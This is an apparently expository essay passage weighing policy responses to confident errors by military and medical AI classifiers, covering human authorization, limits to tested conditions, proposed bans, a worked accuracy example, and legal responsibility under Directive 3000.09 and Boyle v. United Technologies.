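Some hold that **a trained person who authorizes each action is enough**. The best argument for this rule is that nobody has to predict how the software will fail. A commander can compare its label with an intercepted call, a second sensor or a scout's report, none of which shares the classifier's training data. The rule also works for any tool and fits a body of law that already places the duty on people. Its weakness is that a person can authorize an action without verifying the label. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. The rule is probably adequate when the person has independent information and time to use it, but it adds little beyond a signature when an analyst sees only the label.

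**Confining use to tested conditions** avoids that dependence on the individual. Medical device makers already do this, and metadata checks could enforce some of the limits automatically. But in war, an opponent helps choose the conditions. An army that knew a recognizer was approved only for deserts would have a reason to fight elsewhere, or to stay and repaint its vehicles. A new type of vehicle can also appear in the tested terrain, where metadata checks would not reveal it. The rule therefore handles covariate shift much better than semantic shift.

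Others consider some systems too unpredictable to use at all. Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross has called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Confident errors on unfamiliar inputs strengthen this case because no test can cover an input that nobody anticipated, and all copies of a model share its mistakes. If one tired gunner misjudges a car, others may still judge it correctly, but a thousand drones with the same classifier would all misjudge it.

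A ban would still need a workable definition of the weapons it covers. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* points out that the usual definition of autonomous weapons includes ordinary systems that have existed for decades, and warns against "chasing phantom concerns" based on misunderstandings of the technology. A missile-defense battery that fires on fast incoming objects over the sea encounters far fewer unfamiliar inputs than a drone that looks for vehicles in a town. The argument for a ban is therefore strongest for weapons that act without approval in places with many civilians, and much weaker for software that only makes suggestions.

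The opposing worry is that delay or human error can cause more deaths than the machine's mistakes. Directive 3000.09 partly allows for this by not requiring senior review for certain supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks. It also states that minimizing failures doesn't mean "never engaging targets". A former Pentagon official whose office rewrote the directive argues in War on the Rocks that the war in Ukraine has made AI-enabled weapons necessary, because jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot. The case is simpler in medicine, because a casualty can bleed to death while a medic waits for a second opinion.

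Whether the argument succeeds depends on how often the unfamiliar cases occur. Suppose a medic alone chooses the right treatment in 70 percent of cases of every kind, while a system is right in 85 percent of familiar cases and 30 percent of unfamiliar ones. If a share u of all cases is unfamiliar, the system's overall accuracy is

0.85(1 − u) + 0.30u

which is better than the medic's until u reaches about 27 percent. At 10 percent, the system is right in 79.5 percent of cases, so a ban would cost more than nine correct treatments in every 100. But using the system for familiar cases and the medic for the rest would raise accuracy to 83.5 percent. The argument from lives saved is a good reason to use such systems, and also a good reason to find out where their range ends. (A real detector would miss some unfamiliar cases and flag some familiar ones, so the true gain would be smaller.)

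### Who is responsible for a confident error

The debate is over whether a confident error is a defect, for which the developer should be held responsible, or misuse, for which the people who fielded the system should be.

A classifier trained in the desert is working as designed when it gives every object in the snow one of its labels. On that view, whoever used it in the snow is at fault for its errors. Directive 3000.09 supports this view because it makes personnel responsible for the "development, deployment, and use" of AI and instructs commanders to respect the limits of testing. White House policy also holds commanders and agency heads accountable.

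If the developer never stated the range of inputs on which the system is reliable, and the screen showed "military, 98 percent", the user could not have known that the figure was no longer meaningful. The directive's definition of failure includes faulty interaction between people and machines and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield", so an error in new terrain can be a failure of the weapon and not only of its user.

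A documented range would settle many of these cases. If the developer had written "desert only" and a commander used the system in the mountains, responsibility would rest mainly with the commander. If officials had approved the system with no stated range, much of the responsibility would shift to them. American courts already give suppliers some reason to disclose dangers. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a military contractor can escape liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications and the equipment met them, but only if the contractor also warned the government of dangers known to it but not to the government.

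The hardest case is an error on a new vehicle inside the documented range when everyone followed the rules. War-crimes law generally requires intent or knowledge, so an officer who honestly and reasonably believed a confident label may have committed no crime. Critics of autonomous weapons call this a responsibility gap, and it is part of why Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the directive an inadequate response to accountability concerns. Defenders can answer that the law has always treated reasonable mistakes this way, including those of human scouts, and that a state remains responsible for violations by its armed forces even when no individual is guilty. They are correct, but if the mistake was reasonable, there may have been no violation either, and the families of the dead would depend on whatever the state chose to pay them.
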